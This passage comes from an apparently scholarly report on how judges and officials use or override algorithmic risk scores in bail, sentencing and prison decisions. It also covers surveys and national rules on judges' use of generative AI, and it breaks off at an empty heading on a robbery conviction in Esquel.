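The judges tended to depart from the tool's advice by being lenient with young defendants, who received more points because young people reoffend more often. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old with a high score a short sentence may agree that he is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment. But the judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice implied, which no lawful aim explains. A count of overrides at sentencing therefore includes acts of mercy and bias as well as real corrections of the tool.

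### Sixty-two bail judges

Bail gives a cleaner test than sentencing, because the law usually allows judges to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. In an influential study, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past bail cases and simulated its use. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without increasing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. But the simulation compared the model with judges who had never seen its predictions.

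Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who had access to a risk-scoring tool when they decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and again for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for new arrest and releasing everyone else.

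Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

To assess these overrides fairly, the economists compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 with the lowest scores would have behaved if released. They could not observe this directly, because the judge had jailed some of those 80. But defendants came before judges more or less by chance, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The economists used the pattern across judges to estimate how a whole group would behave if every member went free.

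Defendants the judges released missed court or were rearrested 2.4 percentage points more often than those the tool would have released at the same release rate. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and 69 per cent did worse than random release, although the second figure has a wide margin of error.

Random choice could do better because many of the people in jail were not the risky ones. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent, and the estimated rate if judges had released everyone was 14.7 per cent. Since judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply that the jailed defendants would have had a rate of only about 9 per cent if released. The margin of error is again wide, but the estimate is no evidence that judges were picking out the most dangerous people.

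The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the tool, and they did not do it by deferring. Angelova and colleagues found that better and worse judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants whose recorded features looked alike. They differed in how they used information the tool lacked:

- Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little.
- After hearing a case in which some other defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges jailed more low-risk people. Better judges did not.
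- In a survey, better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference.

The findings come from a single city, and the study assumes that predicting misconduct is the judge's only aim, as the law there requires. The results held when the economists counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, so a preference for preventing serious crime probably does not explain them.

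In *Man and Machine* (March 2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this literature and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They drew partly on a randomised trial in Wisconsin that found no significant change in judges' errors. An earlier review of 22 studies had found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no evidence that judges rely too heavily on the tools, because judges override them so often. The studies behind that conclusion cover only judges and a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

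### Spanish prisons and police stations

Officials in Spain seem to override much less. About 750 people work with RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, every day, and about 100 of them are validators, who decide whether the tool's risk level fits the prisoner. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, says that the validators' level matches the algorithm's in 95 per cent of cases or more. That figure comes from a remark to a journalist, and Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs the auditing company Eticas, says that nobody measures how staff handle the tool's suggestions.

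VioGén is the Spanish police's tool for estimating the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form, and the program returns one of five risk levels, which determines protective measures such as visits and patrols. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, and they must justify the change in writing. Martínez Cristóbal, citing a 2022 audit by Eticas, reports that officers change about 5 per cent of ratings. He attributes the low rate to overwork and the extra paperwork, and concludes that officers have given up their own judgment.

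The figures are not enough to support that conclusion. An officer who thinks a VioGén rating is too high has no way to record the disagreement, so the 5 per cent counts only cases where officers thought the rating was too low. Staff also supply the answers that produce the score, so a prison psychologist who considers a man dangerous can answer the vaguer questions more severely and get a computed level that matches her judgement.

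### Why an override rate proves little

A hypothetical tool recommends release or detention for 1,000 defendants and is wrong about 200 of them. One judge overrides it often and another rarely.

| | Frequent overrider | Rare overrider |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 300 | 30 |
| Wrong ones she corrects | 90 | 27 |
| Right ones she spoils | 210 | 3 |
| Errors that remain | 200 − 90 + 210 = 320 | 200 − 27 + 3 = 176 |
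| Accuracy (80% without her) | 68% | 82.4% |

The frequent overrider has some skill at spotting the tool's errors. If she overrode at random, 20 per cent of her overrides would fall on wrong recommendations, and she manages 30 per cent. She still makes the decisions worse, because with only two options, overriding a correct recommendation always produces an error. To improve on the tool, more than half of her overrides have to correct a mistake. This gets harder as the tool gets better. If it errs in only 5 per cent of cases, she has to be ten times better than chance at spotting errors to match the tool's accuracy.

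Officers have reason to raise more ratings when missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. Sending patrols to a woman who is safe wastes police time, but leaving a woman in danger without them could lead to her death. A VioGén officer could reasonably raise ten ratings even if only one of them needed raising, so 5 per cent may be far too few to raise. Judging that requires knowing how often the tool is wrong.

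### Two audits of RisCanvi

For years the only public figures on RisCanvi's accuracy came from a 2014 official report. According to the report, the tool had rated 77 per cent of prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57 per cent of those who did not reoffend as low risk (its specificity). An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 per cent of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong.

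These figures are compatible. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 released prisoners reoffend. The tool flags 85 of them, along with 383 of the 890 who do not reoffend. Only 85 of the 468 people it flags, or 18 per cent, reoffend.

*Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* (Desmarais) describes two later audits, both from 2024, that reached different conclusions. Eticas, which had no inside access, used the only public data it could find, on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015, and interviewed inmates, lawyers and psychologists. It found that the tool was unreliable and that many staff did not trust it or know how it weighted the factors. Dribia had the Catalan justice department's own data for 2015 to 2020 and found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, but it found that the tool underestimated the risk that women and young people would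 harm themselves.

The disagreement arises partly because the data come from different years. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led RisCanvi's development, replied to Eticas that the tool had changed substantially since 2015, as it began distinguishing between types of reoffending in 2016. A psychologist in the prison service told AlgorithmWatch that an update had also moved the cut-off points to reduce false alarms. Unequal access is another reason, since only Dribia could examine the later versions. However, the department had commissioned Dribia's audit, and Dribia's data did not include prisoners' and staff's views of the tool.

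People drew opposite conclusions from Dribia's audit. The department told the Catalan newspaper Ara that it showed a "robust predictive capacity", and government sources put RisCanvi's success rate at 75 to 80 per cent. Martínez Cristóbal reports from the same audit that the full assessment missed 72 per cent of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently, and that the short screening version missed every prisoner who broke the terms of his sentence.

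Both accounts can be true if "success" means the share of correct predictions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prisoners will reoffend violently, and that the tool flags 28 of them, along with 135 (15 per cent) of the other 900. Its predictions are then correct for 28 + 765 = 793 people, or 79 per cent, but it misses 72 of the 100 violent reoffenders. Validators who change at most 5 per cent of the 1,000 ratings could correct no more than 50 of those misses.

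That is more cause for concern than the 95 per cent agreement itself. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a paper on RisCanvi, cites recent work in which assessments were most accurate when trained staff followed a structured method and could overrule the model. But the computer scientist Carlos Castillo Ocaranza found RisCanvi about as accurate as human experts and usually more lenient. If he is right, staff who overrode it more freely might keep more people in prison without predicting any better.

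### Tradition, job or what the judge sees

The available rates come from different jobs and count different things.

| Place | Who overrides | What they override | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Bail judges | Default of release without money | At least two-thirds |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Bail judges | Advice to release or detain | 18% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Pretrial officers | The same advice | About 8%, nearly all harsher |
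| Netherlands | Probation officers | OxRec category | 22% |
| Catalonia | Prison staff | RisCanvi level | 5% or less |
| Spain | Police | VioGén level | About 5%, only upward |

Legal tradition does not explain this pattern well. The Netherlands and Spain both have civil-law systems, but Dutch officers departed from their tool at least four times as often as Catalan prison staff. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers and judges used the same tool under the same law, but the officers overrode it less than half as often as the judges. The officers' override rate was closer to that of the Spanish police than to that of the judges.

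The officer's job probably matters more. A pretrial officer in that city needs a supervisor's approval to recommend an override, and a VioGén officer has to write a justification. Both risk blame if someone they rated as safe turns violent, which may help explain why pretrial officers' overrides are nearly all harsher. The American judges could override for any reason. Comparing the American and Spanish figures therefore largely means comparing judges with subordinate staff, and there is no Spanish figure for judges to compare with the 18 per cent.

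Legal tradition could still affect oversight through the way countries choose judges. Many American judges have to win elections, whereas Spanish judges have careers in a state service. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which summarises a brief by Stevenson and Doleac on Kentucky and Virginia, argues that political pressure on judges obstructs reforms of this kind. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election followed algorithmic advice to detain much more often just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual behaviour, and misconduct barely changed. So a judge's override rate can change a lot without any change in how well she predicts.

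The officials also receive different information. The bail judges got a score and an explicit recommendation, so researchers can count how often they rejected it. The Catalan judge gets a RisCanvi risk level inside a longer report on the prisoner. RisCanvi includes no recommendation on leave, so granting leave to a high-risk prisoner is not an override in the American sense.

Pennsylvania went further in hiding the score. When the state introduced a sentencing tool in 2020, judges saw only a small box that read "Additional Information" if the tool rated the defendant low or high risk, without specifying which, and "NA" if the rating was moderate. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study of 23 judges and other officials, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the box. Pennsylvania is a common-law state, and its experience suggests that a tool's presentation can matter as much as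 the freedom to reject it.

Most of the data needed to distinguish these explanations are obtainable. To measure the effect of the job, Catalonia would have to link four records for each application: the computed level, the validator's level, the prison board's proposal and the judge's decision. Something similar has been done on a large scale in New York City, where the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) matched judges' decisions to the city's release tool in 251,917 arraignments (defendants' first court appearances) from 2021 to 2023.

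Researchers could use the same Catalan records to measure how much the label itself sways judges. Prisoners just below and just above the cutoff between medium and high risk are nearly identical, so a sharp drop in approvals at the cutoff would be caused by the label. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice switched from release to detain. Researchers could then compare judges who receive reports that state the risk level with judges who receive reports that only describe the prisoner. If approvals drop just as sharply in the second group, the label is probably influencing decisions through the staff who write the reports.

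The Level of Service questionnaire would suit a test of legal tradition because staff in many countries use it and much of RisCanvi's design comes from it. Researchers would have to compare people in the same job, with similar caseloads and similar rules on justifying an override, or they would again be measuring the effects of the job rather than those of legal tradition.

Judging whether overrides are correct requires records of what people did afterwards, and these are hardest to interpret for VioGén. When an officer raises a rating, the police also increase the woman's protection. If no attack follows, the officer may have been wrong about the danger, or the protection may have worked.

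## Experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

An override rate measures how often officials reject a score, but not what they would have decided without seeing it. Researchers can find that out by showing the score in a random half of cases and withholding it in the rest.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a modern risk score with real judges and defendants. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, rates a defendant's risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, based on age, current charge and criminal record. It also flags people with a raised risk of violence. A second formula, which reflects the county's priorities, turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge can release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return) or demand cash bail.

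Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived. Staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers. The researchers then counted missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes.

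The interim data covered 1,891 first arrests, and the score seemed to make almost no difference. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in 943 cases without the score and 705 in 948 cases with it. About 28 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second went on to commit a new crime. There was some sign that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

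The totals were equal, but who had to pay changed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, which existed for every case whether or not the judge saw them.

| Judge's decision and tool's recommendation | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge signature bond, tool cash bail | 195 | 162 |
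| Judge cash bail, tool signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge rejected the recommendation 48 per cent of the time after seeing it, and disagreed with it 57 per cent of the time without seeing it. Seeing the advice therefore changed roughly 8 in 100 of these decisions, and most of the decisions that matched the advice would have been the same without it.

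Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results of the whole trial, with a two-year follow-up, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found modest shifts towards the tool's recommendations. Among people rated 5 for new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the score was available and 58 per cent when it was not. The score made no significant difference to new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

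They offer two tentative explanations. The score may have sorted people poorly, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect, as they estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If the score changed 56 decisions in every 1,000, as the interim figures suggest, and 5 per cent of those people would respond to bail in this way, it altered the behaviour of about three people. A trial of this size could not detect so small an effect, so the unchanged crime rate is weak evidence that the judges ignored the score.

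The prosecutor and the defence lawyer saw the score whenever the judge did. The trial therefore measured the effect of showing it to all three, and the lawyers' arguments about it may account for part of the shift.

### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

Measuring whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate is difficult because nobody knows whether a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this problem by using the random assignment. The groups with and without the score should contain about the same share of people who would behave if released on a signature bond. If showing the score raises by one percentage point the share of people who are released this way and behave, it must therefore lower the share given unnecessary bail by one point.

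In the interim data, 494 of 943 people (52.4 per cent) got a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge decided without the score. With the score, 503 of 948 did (53.1 per cent), so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 points. Releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. The two kinds of error together fell by less than 2 points, which chance could easily produce in groups this small. The full analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in any of the three outcomes, and no sign that the score made the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

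The tool alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required unnecessary bail more often. This comparison gives only a range, since some people whom the tool would have released had to post bail. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that ends in a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. The tool alone was not clearly better at any weighting tested.

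Angelova and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of judges in their mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool, which seems to contradict this result, but they compared each judge with a tool that released the same number of people. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of people, while the judge demanded it from 25 per cent. A stricter cut-off produces more unnecessary bail even if the tool ranks people well, so part of the tool's poor result comes from the county's choice of cut-off.

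The same analysis tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, by asking it to act as a Dane County judge. The model was also harsher than the human judge and made more errors. However, it received only the facts used to calculate the score, while the judge had the police account and heard from the lawyers. The result is weak evidence of how the much stronger models of 2026 would perform.

These findings come from interim data on about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. The judge also switched between cases with and without a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to argue that such a design cannot show how judges would act if they always had the score. A judge who sees a score in every case might come to rely on it, or stop reading it.

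### The same score in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues 2026) reports on a second trial of the same tool, in four Utah counties. The judges decided bail from electronic files, without a hearing or arguments from either side. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal records they looked up. They also saw the tool's score if the defendant was in the group assigned to receive one.

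The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests. Judges released 18.3 per cent of people without cash bail when they had no risk score and 23.6 per cent when they had one. Judges in Utah were much harsher than the tool, the reverse of the pattern in Wisconsin. Among people whom the tool would have released, judges demanded cash from about 80 per cent without the score and 72 per cent with it. A risk score therefore does not consistently make judges harsher or more lenient. In Utah it made them more lenient because they started out so strict.

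Whether the Utah judges did better with the score depends on what counts as a mistake. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into people who would not offend with or without bail, people whom bail would stop from offending, people whom it would push into offending, and people who would offend regardless. An ordinary risk score groups those whom bail would stop with those who would offend regardless, although bail helps only with the former. The more weight one gives to the harm of bail itself, the better the decisions made with the score look. At other weightings, the data are not enough to tell whether decisions were better with or without the score.

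The trials differed in their judges, local bail habits and cut-offs as well as in whether lawyers were present, so they cannot show why the shift was larger in Utah. The absence of lawyers there may have contributed, since lawyers might have given the judge reasons to discount the score.

### Lay people and professionals

Laboratory experiments can vary more than a court would allow, but participants' decisions don't affect real defendants. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants from old court data and estimated, in steps of 10 per cent, the chance that the person would be arrested or miss court if released. Half the design included a tool's prediction. The tool had an AUC of 0.67, similar to that of tools courts use. Participants earned more for accurate estimates.

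Participants who saw the tool's prediction still did worse than the tool, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that they did better than those who did not see it. More confident participants tended to be less accurate. Participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been for them.

Green and Chen measured the tool's influence by how far it moved people towards its figure. Suppose participants without the tool put a defendant's risk at 30 per cent, the tool gives 50 per cent, and participants who see that figure average 40 per cent. They have moved half the distance, so the influence is 0.5. When the tool gave a higher risk than people guessed without it, its influence was 25.9 per cent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to give a higher figure than the tool's for Black defendants. The tool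 did not use race, but the defendants' profiles mentioned it. A test of the tool alone would have missed this bias, because it arose in how people used the output.

*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk on these experiments, adds that the scores made participants more risk-averse. Other laboratory studies found weaker effects. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, advice changed people's predictions in only 7 per cent of cases.

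Such studies probably overstate how well people predict reoffending. An earlier experiment had found lay people as accurate as COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reproduced that result under similar conditions, but found algorithms more accurate on three other datasets. Participants in the original experiment had learned after each guess whether they were right, which judges rarely do. Laboratory profiles also leave out the irrelevant details that fill real case files.

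*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would do better, using a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. The study compared online recruits with students and practitioners of data science, criminology and social work, including people who use RisCanvi at work. Participants estimated the chance that a released prisoner would return to prison within two years, saw the tool's estimate and could then revise their own.

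Every group became slightly more accurate after seeing the tool, and the specialists outperformed the online recruits. In discussions afterwards, professionals rejected full automation but valued the tool for training and for checking difficult cases. This is the most encouraging of the laboratory results, although Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who co-wrote the study, led RisCanvi's development. The participants also had time to think about each case and no supervisor to answer to, whereas RisCanvi staff, who accept 95 per cent of its risk levels, work under different pressures.

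Judges can show the same problems as lay people. In a 2020 experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 340 American judges read about a convicted defendant described as either relatively poor or relatively affluent. Adding risk information made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. The experiment used a single invented case, so it cannot show how large the effect is in court.

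### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Green and Chen distinguish between following a machine despite evidence against it and failing to notice that it has made a mistake. The Dane County trial measured influence, which is not the same as bias because moving towards good advice is sensible. Measuring the bias requires cases in which the researcher knows that the advice is wrong.

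Researchers have tried several procedural remedies for it, mostly on lay people:

- **Deciding first.** In 2021 Fogliato and colleagues had 531 lay people predict rearrest. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses their data, explains that some saw the score at once and others made a prediction before seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the score first anchored people to it. But their participants spent under ten seconds on most cases, so a careful judge might react differently.
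- **Showing the score selectively.** *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested an assistant that showed its prediction only when it expected this to help. People decided better than when they always saw the prediction. The Dane County analysis points the same way, since it suggested giving the judge the score only for people with high ratings and a violence flag. The expected gain there was tiny, about one error fewer per 100 cases.
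- **Giving error rates.** Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) asked lay people to act as jurors. Hearing an error rate made them less likely to convict on fingerprint evidence. It made no difference for voice comparison, a newer technique that they already doubted.
- **Hearing an opposing expert.** Levett and Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors a trial transcript in which an expert relied on either sound or flawed research. A second expert who criticised the first made jurors more sceptical in both cases, without making them better at telling the two apart.
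- **Having to answer for the decision.** Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) put students through a simulated flight task with an unreliable computer aid. Those who knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors.

The experiment with opposing experts weakens the case for the adversarial model. A defence expert helps a jury only if her criticism carries more weight when the software is faulty. If it lowers trust in sound and faulty software alike, it has the same effect as a judge who overrides the software at random. However, real trials allow longer cross-examination than a transcript does, and the defence expert may have found an actual fault in the code.

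The flight experiment gives some support to the duty to write reasons, which also makes a judge answer for her decision. The support is indirect because the students expected questions about their accuracy, whereas a German judge expects an appeal court to check whether her reasons are coherent.

The format of a score also affects people's judgments. Earlier studies reviewed by Portela and colleagues found that people made more accurate predictions from numbers than from labels such as "high risk". People also perceived the risk of violence as greater when it was given as a frequency, such as 20 in 100, rather than a percentage. The effect of an instruction to disclose error rates could therefore depend on its wording.

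### Judges from both traditions

None of these experiments compared common-law with civil-law judges. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2021) did so in *Judges in the Lab*, but without an algorithm. They gave 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States the same international criminal appeal and up to 55 minutes to decide it. A computer logged which documents each judge opened. The judges' use of documents and their written reasons differed between countries, but not systematically between common law and civil law. This is some of the best evidence against a strong effect of tradition on how judges reason. The experiment did not test how tradition affects what reaches the judge, such as an official expert's report or a defence expert's attack on it.

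In 2025 Posner and Saran gave a version of the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. It followed precedent and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic, whereas American federal judges had done the reverse. The experiment did not test how judges respond to the model's advice. There is also little evidence from working courts. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, reviewed AI in British civil, family and administrative justice and found no evaluation of a deployed tool that tested whether human oversight worked.

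An experiment on the effect of legal tradition would give judges from several countries in each tradition the same translated files, at a stage that professional judges decide everywhere, such as sentencing. Most files would include a correct risk score, but a few would include a false one, produced by a fault like OxRec's swapped formulas, and enough information for a careful reader to notice the error. The researchers would randomly vary whether judges had to write reasons, whether they saw the score before or after making a first decision, whether they read an opposing expert's report, and whether they learned the tool's error rate.

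A high rejection rate alone proves little, so the experiment should measure the share of false scores that judges reject minus the share of correct scores they reject. Because judges would be randomly assigned to write reasons or not, the experiment could show the effect of that requirement in each country. Researchers could not assign judges to a legal tradition, so differences between countries might still come from training or caseload.

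The main obstacle is the number of judges needed. If writing reasons raises the share of false scores that judges reject from 30 to 40 per cent, detecting this reliably takes about 350 judges in each group, with each judge seeing one false score. Detecting whether the effect is ten points larger in one tradition than in the other takes roughly 2,800 judges in all, more than nine times as many as Spamann and colleagues recruited. Giving each judge several false scores would reduce that number, but judges who notice one may start looking for others.

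## Judges' own use of generative AI: surveys, guidance and rulings

The researchers in Wisconsin and Utah knew which judges had seen a risk score because they controlled who received one in their trials. Nobody controls judges' access to chatbots, programs that write text in reply to typed instructions, in this way. A judge can open one on her own phone, ask it to summarise a file or draft a paragraph, and sign the result. Appeals, expert reports and requests for data are of little use unless somebody knows that the court used a tool, and the prosecutor and the defendant may never find out.

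### What judges report

The best recent figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 from 1,738 US federal judges. Of these, 112 replied (22.3 per cent). Just over 60 per cent of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research, at 30 per cent, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5 per cent. Respondents preferred the AI features of legal databases such as Westlaw to general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

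The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. About 69 of the 112 judges who responded had used AI. The true share in the sample could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of the 390 judges who did not respond had used it, to 91 per cent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer. Bankruptcy judges, who do not try criminal cases, replied most often and supplied 31 of the 112 responses.

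Most surveys elsewhere are older and include court staff. UNESCO (2024) reports a 2023 survey of people who work in the justice system, and *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) analyses three Colombian surveys from 2024.

| Survey | Who replied | Response rate | Had used AI for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, late 2023 | 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and others in 96 countries | Not known | 44% |
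| Colombia, start of an AI course | 1,391 judges and staff | 99% of those enrolled | 34% |
| Colombia, end of the course | 824 judges and staff | 58% of those enrolled | 56% |
| Colombia, all court personnel, July 2024 | 3,152 judges and staff | About 8% | 29% |
| US federal courts, December 2025 | 112 judges | 22.3% | Over 60% |

The gap between Colombia and the United States is weak evidence about the effect of legal tradition. The American survey came almost a year and a half later, and it counted AI features built into research databases that judges already used. The Colombians had volunteered for a 50-hour AI course, and only about a third of them were judges.

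Colombian users most often asked chatbots to find case law (59 per cent), legislation or definitions. More than 80 per cent used free versions, whose terms often let the company reuse what people type, including details of a criminal file. In Brazil, 1,681 judges, about 9 per cent of those asked, replied to a survey that Gutiérrez and Peralta summarise. About half used chatbots for general information and 15 per cent for case law.

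Few people admit to copying a chatbot's answer unchecked. In Colombia, 4 per cent admitted it at the start of the course and 1 per cent at the end, and the Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* gives an international figure of 6 per cent. But people who say they check may read every cited case or only glance at the page, and judges who know they should check have a reason to say they do.

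Judges may also not know how their staff use AI. In the American survey, 39.8 per cent of judges reported that others in their chambers used it for legal research. About a fifth of the judges formally ban AI in chambers, which gives a clerk who uses it anyway a reason not to tell the judge.

### What governments announce

Guitton, Druta and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in the judiciary*, studied official announcements of AI in the courts of 28 advanced democracies. They found three predictors of such announcements: more days to trial, a government further to the left, and more technology adoption by governments in neighbouring countries.

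The study's abstract does not mention legal tradition, so the study is not evidence for or against an effect of tradition. Its finding about neighbours would also be hard to separate from tradition. France borders Spain and Italy, and all three share the civil-law tradition, so a country that copies its neighbours will often be copying courts like its own. A group of 28 advanced democracies can include only a handful of common-law countries, too few to show anything but a large difference between traditions.

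Official announcements also may not reflect actual use. A ministry may publicise a transcription tool that few courts have installed, while hundreds of judges quietly use ChatGPT. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*, which covers criminal proceedings in selected countries, counts only express mentions of AI in official sources and warns that it may miss broader or implied uses. Such a list would miss a judge's private use of a chatbot.

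### Four sets of rules

England and Wales, Italy, Brazil and Colombia all hold judges responsible for everything they sign, but differ on whether judges must disclose using generative AI to write it.

English judges have had Microsoft's Copilot since April 2025, and the senior judiciary updated its guidance that October. The guidance does not generally require judges to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so disclosure is voluntary. According to Sargeant, a tax tribunal judge in September 2025 became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that he had used Copilot. He used it to summarise the parties' documents and did the evaluation himself. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has described using it to look for inconsistencies in his draft judgments.

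These uses carry different risks. A judge who uses AI to check a finished draft has already made up her mind, but one who starts from an AI summary may never read a passage that would have changed her decision. Lawyers face a similar problem when a phone search misses a relevant message.

Italy's 2025 law reserves decisions on law, facts and evidence to the judge. It requires lawyers to tell their clients when they use AI, but its article on judges contains no similar duty. Italy instead tries to control which systems reach the courts by having the Ministry of Justice authorise them until the EU's AI Act, which classes such tools as high-risk, fully applies. The judiciary's governing council added recommendations in 2025 and updated them on 22 July 2026 (*Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato*, 2026). Judges who don't use chatbots may still read the cases that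 an AI-run legal database ranks first. *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice* (De Robbio, 2026) counts such databases among the risks to judges' independence.

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, adopted Resolution 615 in early 2025. AI may draft a decision, but the judge must interpret, check and revise it, Itabira Online reported when the council approved the rules. The judge may choose whether to mention the AI in the judgment, but the court's system must automatically log its use for monitoring and possible audit. The log covers only tools connected to that system, so it misses a chatbot on a judge's phone. The resolution also bars systems that predict reoffending from people's traits or behaviour to help justify a decision.

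Colombia's rules on judges' use of AI came out of a case about a boy with autism whose family wanted his health insurer to waive its charges for therapy. A judge ruled for the boy on appeal and listed his questions to ChatGPT 3.5, with its answers, at the end of his decision. In ruling T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court upheld his use of the chatbot because he had turned to it only after reasoning his way to a decision. The court held that a decision without a human judge's own assessment would be invalid, required judges to be open about their use of AI, and told the council that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines. The council did so in December 2024, telling judges not to use the free versions of commercial chatbots.

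A weakness of the court's timing test is that the parties have to trust the judge's account of when he consulted the chatbot, because he can put its answers at the end of a ruling no matter when he obtained them.

| Place | Must the judge disclose AI use? | Who can check | Remedy for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Generally no | An appeal court, from the reasons | Ordinary appeal |
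| Italy | The 2025 law does not require it | The ministry, for the systems it authorises | Ordinary appeal |
| Brazil | Judge's choice, with an automatic log | The court and the national council | Ordinary appeal, without access to the log as of right |
| Colombia | Yes | The parties, from the judgment | Annulment if no human judge decided |

Rules on judges' use of AI do not divide neatly by legal tradition. Neither common-law England nor civil-law Italy requires judges to tell the defendant they used AI, while Colombia, also a civil-law country, does. Damaška's theory fits the United States better. He expected officials of roughly equal standing to run their own affairs, and American federal judges largely set their own AI policies. Jaitley and colleagues found that one in three permits AI in chambers, one in five prohibits it and one in four has no official policy. A defendant's protection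 against unchecked chatbot output therefore depends partly on which judge gets the case.

Quebec took a stricter line than any of these four. In March 2026 *La Presse* reported that a judge's decision had cited cases that did not exist. Lee (2026) explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that the province's courts then jointly barred judges from using generative AI to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons. Judges may still use it to correct or translate their own writing.

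### A robbery conviction in Esquel

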